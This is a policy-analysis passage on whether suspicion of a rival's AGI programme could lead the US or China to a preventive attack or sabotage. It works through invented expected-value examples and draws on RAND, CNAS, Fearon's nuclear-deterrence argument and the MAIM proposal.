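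Nobody can observe q while the United States is racing, because China's present conduct is a response to that racing. American officials could learn something from a limited, visible halt, such as a six-month pause in training at one large site. If Beijing responded by pooling its chips, the objectors would have a much stronger case, and the United States would have lost only part of its lead.

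## When could belief in a rival's programme lead to an attack?

A government that believes its rival is building AGI can race, negotiate, wait, or try to stop the programme by force. A preventive attack uses force or sabotage now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It differs from a pre-emptive attack, which a state launches because it thinks the other side is about to strike. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND notes that a pre-emptive war may be legal, while a merely preventive one usually isn't. Training an AI model is not an attack, so force against an AGI programme would almost always be preventive.

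A motive is not enough to start a war. Mueller observes that states have always had many enemies, yet wars between states are rare, particularly in the past 80 years. He therefore focuses on what might persuade leaders that attacking is a good idea.

### From an estimate to an attack

To attack, leaders would have to believe five claims, all of which experts dispute: that the rival has a programme, that it will succeed, that success would be decisive, that an attack would work, and that they could withstand the consequences.

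Even analysts who take AGI seriously are unsure that China has a programme to build it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which former White House official Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security, calls China's approach a "messy and still-developing mix". It finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but doesn't guide Chinese AI the way it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so.

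Forecasts of when a programme might succeed differ by decades. RAND commissioned the 2025 collection with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In it, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps thinks full AGI is 15 to 30 years away.

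Building AGI might not give a state a decisive advantage either. CNAS argues that the state would still have to convert AGI into wealth, power and influence, which could sometimes prove unworkable. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) leaves the question open. It offers a framework for distinguishing temporary early leads from self-reinforcing ones, and accepts that AGI may differ from earlier technologies in ways that make a lead last.

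The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned in September 2026 that strikes on Chinese data centres would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. Mueller thinks both countries' nuclear arsenals do much to discourage large attacks, but that some attacks would be too small or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response. Nobody knows in advance how large or unambiguous an attack would have to be to provoke one.

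### What an attack seems to be worth

Four of these beliefs can be combined in a rough estimate:

value of attacking = chance of a programme × chance that it succeeds × share of the threat an attack removes × loss feared

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival's programme would have a 0.5 chance of success, and that a state fears a loss of 100 if it succeeds. An attack would remove 0.3 of the threat but cause the state a loss of 8. If the chance that the programme exists is 20%, the expected benefit of attacking is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 100, or 3, which is less than the 8 lost by attacking. At 75% the benefit is about 11, and the attack appears worthwhile. The benefit equals the loss of 8 at about 53%.

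The analyst in the earlier example held these estimates before and after seeing a country pool its chips. If the country was short of chips, and so might have pooled them anyway, the estimate rose only to 33%. The value of attacking would then be 5, still below the cost. Whether a rival attacks could therefore depend on one assumption about why a government moved its chips.

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

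| Assumptions | Value at 20% | Value at 75% | Cost | When an attack appears worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 | 11 | 8 | At 75% only |
| AGI is not decisive, so the loss feared is 30 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 8 | At neither |
| AGI means permanent domination, so the loss feared is 1,000 | 30 | 113 | 8 | At both |
| Deniable sabotage removes 0.05 of the threat and costs 1 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | At 75% only |
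| The attack has a 1% chance of starting a war that costs 1,000 | 3 | 11 | 18 | At neither |

As in the racing game, beliefs about the prize can matter more than beliefs about the rival. A leader who fears a loss of 1,000 would attack if there were a 6% chance that the rival had a programme, but one who fears a loss of 30 would not attack even if the programme were certain. Sabotage becomes worthwhile at 40%, a lower chance than an open attack requires, because the attacker loses so little by it. Mueller considers small attacks harder to deter for much the same reason, and warns that a small war can grow into a big one.

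The original cost of 8 leaves out the most important danger, that the rival retaliates and the fighting escalates. If analysts put the chance that the rival has the programme at 75%, a chance of about one in 300 of a war costing 1,000 is enough to make the attack a mistake. Nobody can estimate the chance of war between nuclear powers that precisely. If it is as high as 1%, it adds 10 to the cost of the attack, for a total of 18. No evidence about the rival's programme could then justify attacking, because the value of the attack never exceeds 15.

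An attack could also create the programme it was meant to stop. An estimate of 75% leaves a 25% chance that the rival has no programme. If half of the states without a programme would respond to an attack by starting one, with the same 0.5 chance of success, the attacker adds 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 100, or about 6, to its own expected losses. That is more than the net gain of 3 it expected from attacking. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put many more people and much more money into secret work on a nuclear bomb.

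The loss of 100 also assumes that the rival would use AGI to dominate others. If the attacker thinks this only 40% likely, the expected loss falls to 40 and the value of attacking at 75% falls to 4.5. So the attacker has to judge both whether the rival is building AGI and what it wants AGI for, and chips and budgets are poor evidence on the second question. The calculation also compares attacking now with doing nothing, but a government could also wait for better evidence, tighten its export controls or negotiate.

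### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

James Fearon, the political scientist who modelled tied hands and sunk costs, makes the collection's main argument that the loss would be low. He thinks AGI is unlikely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons, which let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it has not been able to make North Korea give up its own. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid the stronger one. It follows that even if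 AGI made one country vastly richer, that country could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

To escape this situation, a state would need either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons. Fearon considers both unlikely. A first strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. In an invented example with 1,000 independent steps that each work 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only 37% of the time. The defender can keep adding decoys and other countermeasures, and the attacker would have no real data from which to estimate its chances, however capable its AI.

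His argument implies that a nuclear power should expect a smaller loss from a rival's AGI and a larger one from attacking another nuclear power to prevent it. Neither implication helps a country that has no nuclear weapons or nuclear ally.

Fearon does allow for some military advantages. The first state to use AGI well might seize territory that its opponent would not risk a nuclear war to defend. He also discusses how better targeting could help China in an attack on Taiwan. A one-sided advantage in cyber operations could also greatly help conventional forces for a time. These exceptions are important because Taiwan is a likely place for a war between the United States and China to begin, but they fall far short of the world domination that would justify a loss of 1,000.

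Rendall and colleagues raise a different objection, that even if states are wrong to fear a disarming first strike, the fear could make them quick to use force in a crisis. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which two states each fear the other will strike first.

### Beliefs, ambiguity and speed

Mueller's central argument is that deterrence depends less on how fast a country is really approaching AGI, or on what AGI would really do, than on what decision-makers expect. A leader who has never heard of Fearon's argument, or doesn't accept it, will act as if the loss were 1,000.

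A series of RAND exercises supports him. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that participants' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. The exercises show how a choice of definition could affect advice about force, but not what a president would do, because people in an exercise risk nothing by being aggressive.

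Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, points out that telling policymakers how powerful AGI might be could make an attack more likely, while saying little would leave them uninformed. Mueller advises the American government not to exaggerate AGI's military potential while the United States leads the race and its rival feels insecure.

Kreps places the danger in the years before AGI arrives, the "pre-AGI zone", when states are unsure of each other's capabilities, intentions and limits and tend to assume the worst. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that reaching AGI quickly and fairly openly could be safer than a long, uncertain approach. AGI might also help governments predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

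Her argument supports openness better than speed. A shorter race is safer only if hurrying doesn't raise the annual risk too much. If the chance of a war over AI were 2% a year, the total risk would be about 33% over 20 years and 10% over five. But if hurrying raised the annual risk to 8%, a five-year race would be about as dangerous as the 20-year one. The openness she assumes, with published test results and visible use of compute, would reduce ambiguity in a slow race too. She also concedes that a state hoping for a temporary advantage may prefer secrecy, and names China as a possible example.

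Brundage regards speed as the danger. He argues that companies already cut corners to stay ahead, and that governments will do the same as they depend more on AI. He describes a "flash war" that automated systems could start and escalate before anyone understood what was happening. He also describes a state attacking a rival to stop it from deploying AI that might neutralise the attacker's nuclear weapons. He calls this pre-emptive war, though in Mueller's terms it would usually be preventive.

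The Cold War rivals had years to develop hotlines, doctrines and arms control. Brundage thinks AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, and that a leader might therefore feel compelled to attack on incomplete information. Evidence about AI programmes is usually poor, and waiting for better evidence is riskier when the situation is changing quickly. A leader who expects a rival to reach AGI next month may act on an estimate that they would have asked analysts to check if AGI seemed ten years away.

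Kreps and Brundage disagree mainly about how openly states would race, and less about how crises start. Kreps could be right if a fast race made governments publish more, but competition seems more likely to make them hide their progress. That would produce the ambiguity she fears and leave less time to resolve it.

### Which side would attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios and find that the probability of war is low in all of them. They conclude that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Commentators usually imagine the second kind of attack, in which a country that is behind strikes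 the leader before the leader reaches AGI.

They base the likelihood of an attack on four variables: how large and fast a shift in power leaders expect, how well they think an attack would work, what they would lose by attacking, and whether they think conflict with the rival is inevitable. According to Clark's summary, the odds are highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages quickly, and expect both to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

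The calculation suggests why a monopoly on AGI might be more dangerous than the race to get one. A country that has AGI knows it is possible, so it might put its rival's chance of success at 90% instead of 50%. Its own AGI might also help it remove 50% of the threat instead of 30%. If the country thinks there is a 75% chance that its rival has a programme, these changes raise the value of attacking from 11 to 34. The country might also expect its new capabilities to protect it from retaliation, although Fearon would warn against relying on that.

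If Chinese leaders expect an American monopoly to lead to an attack on China's laboratories, they have more reason to stop the monopoly from forming. American leaders would have the same reason if China were ahead. So the finding that attacks before AGI are less likely depends partly on neither side expecting to be attacked afterwards.

American companies announce their efforts to build AGI, so Chinese leaders have little reason to doubt that these efforts exist. If they put the chance of this at 95% and accepted the other invented numbers, the value of attacking would be 14, well above the cost of 8. China has not attacked, so its leaders presumably doubt another part of the argument, fear the consequences, or have other plans.

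Mueller suggests that China might plan to copy American advances quickly, a strategy known as fast following. Attacking American laboratories would then interrupt the work China hoped to copy, so espionage would make more sense. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. There is no public sign that Beijing has chosen fast following, but the possibility shows that an American lead would not necessarily alarm China enough to provoke an attack.

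### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes keeping the peace through the threat of preventive attack, and calls this central idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as an analogue of nuclear deterrence, under which a state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would face sabotage by its rivals. If every state expected this, none would make the bid.

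A state that builds superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and threaten its rivals' survival. Either possibility gives rivals a reason to stop the project. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates this argument as a forecast that great powers will forcibly prevent each other from racing to superintelligence, perhaps first through cyberattacks and possibly through physical strikes.

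This policy requires one fewer judgement of intent than an ordinary preventive attack. If the danger is that a state will lose control of its AI, its rivals don't have to know whether it wants to dominate them. They still have to work out how close it is to superintelligence and tell an aggressive bid from a large commercial project, both of which are hard to do from outside.

Critics therefore question the whole mechanism. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, whose author had earlier criticised the proposal with two RAND colleagues, argues that the threat is not credible. It cites the number of targets and argues that intelligence on a rival's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify starting a war. It also finds no obvious threshold for an attack. A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but AI advances through a series of better models, any of which might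 be the one that warrants a response. A state could start a war over a model that posed little threat, or wait for certainty and act too late.

Sabotage can be limited, which gives MAIM one advantage over nuclear deterrence. A government that would never launch a missile might well disrupt a single project. However, a limited attack also removes less of the threat, and the victim can rebuild.

The proposal also makes vulnerability useful, since a country whose AI projects are easy to sabotage frightens its rivals less. Mueller finds this form of reassurance difficult in practice, because the American industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and is mostly privately owned. He adds that a country cannot maximise both protection, which deters attack, and vulnerability, which reassures. Choosing between them requires a judgement of what China wants. Easily disrupted laboratories might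 calm Chinese leaders who mainly fear American dominance, but they invite an attack if those leaders are looking for a chance to get ahead.

Brundage proposes tying the threat of force to published rules instead. Countries would agree on safety and security standards, check compliance, and reserve military action for extreme violations. A coalition could then cite a specific breach rather than guess at a rival's plans. This would make the threshold for an attack less ambiguous, but the standards don't exist yet, and violations would be hard to prove because AI falls in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone for arms control.

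### Should governments plan for an attack?

CNAS recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends better tracking of the resources AGI would require, preparations to reverse-engineer or steal Chinese AGI, and talks with China. At an online event in early September 2026, Stokes said that agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

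The press mostly covered the most extreme option. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that the study discusses missiles and bombs but describes them as the most dangerous choice. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Iran has already struck data centres, hitting Amazon's in the Gulf in March 2026, but it did not do so to prevent AGI, and the strikes are not a precedent for a war between nuclear powers.

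The recommendation is easier to defend than the headline. CNAS itself doubts that China is committed to AGI and that AGI would automatically bring dominance, so an exercise could well lead officials to reject an attack. They would also do better to decide in peacetime what evidence would justify an attack than to argue about it during a crisis. Iraq in 2003 shows what can happen when leaders want to act and the standard of proof is unclear. But an exercise could instead lead officials to favour an attack if it made force seem normal or assumed from the start that China was about to reach AGI. It would be more useful if some of the Chinese programmes in it turned out not to exist.

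TechRadar rightly asks how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether China could use the same reasoning to justify bombing American data centres. If suspicion of an AGI programme justifies an attack, China has a stronger case than the United States, because American companies are ahead and openly say they want to build AGI.

Even planning can affect how a rival judges American intentions. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* treats the study as evidence that American efforts to contain Chinese technology have turned into "fantasies of force". The newspaper points to Stokes's past job and the think tank's founders, who include a later White House official. These links make the study somewhat stronger evidence of American intentions than an ordinary essay. But think tanks study many options that governments never adopt, so Chinese analysts should raise their estimate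 of the chance of an American attack only slightly. Global Times makes the same error as Americans who treat every Chinese article on superintelligence as state policy, though, as a state newspaper, it may have chosen the most alarming interpretation on purpose.

### Preparing for either answer

A government can also choose policies that make sense whether or not its rival has a programme. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. They draw on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Their priority is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however its development unfolds, and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

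The calculation shows how resilience could deter an attack. If spare capacity and better protection reduced the share of the threat that an attack removes from 0.3 to 0.1, attacking would be worth at most 5, even to a rival certain that the programme existed. Because this is less than the cost of 8, a rational rival would not attack. The Americans could rely on this without knowing whether Chinese leaders wanted AGI, wanted to follow, or were undecided. Countermeasures against AI-enabled forces would also reduce the loss that Americans feared from Chinese success, and therefore their own temptation to attack.

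Mueller described several limits of resilience in 2025. Much of the cost comes at the start, and duplicate facilities and stricter security could slow the industry they protect. Companies that don't see the need may resist. Attackers can also look for whatever remains unprotected. Making an attack less effective deters a rival only if it has much to lose by trying. A rival that risks almost nothing through deniable sabotage may try it even with a small chance of success, so Mueller also wants a better ability to identify who was responsible.

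A country using this strategy must still make some judgement about its rival's intentions to decide how much to spend on resilience. A country that expects an attack next year will spend more than one that expects AGI in 2045. Some countermeasures could also look offensive to the rival they are meant to stop. If AGI really gave its owner an overwhelming advantage, other countries might not be able to withstand it at all, so the strategy partly depends on Fearon being right.

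Protecting data centres from attack can also make hidden programmes harder to find. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing and hardening data centres so that AGI development would not depend on a few vulnerable sites. But dispersed data centres are harder for foreign analysts to count. A country that spread its chips over many protected sites to make an attack pointless could look, from outside, as if it were hiding a programme.
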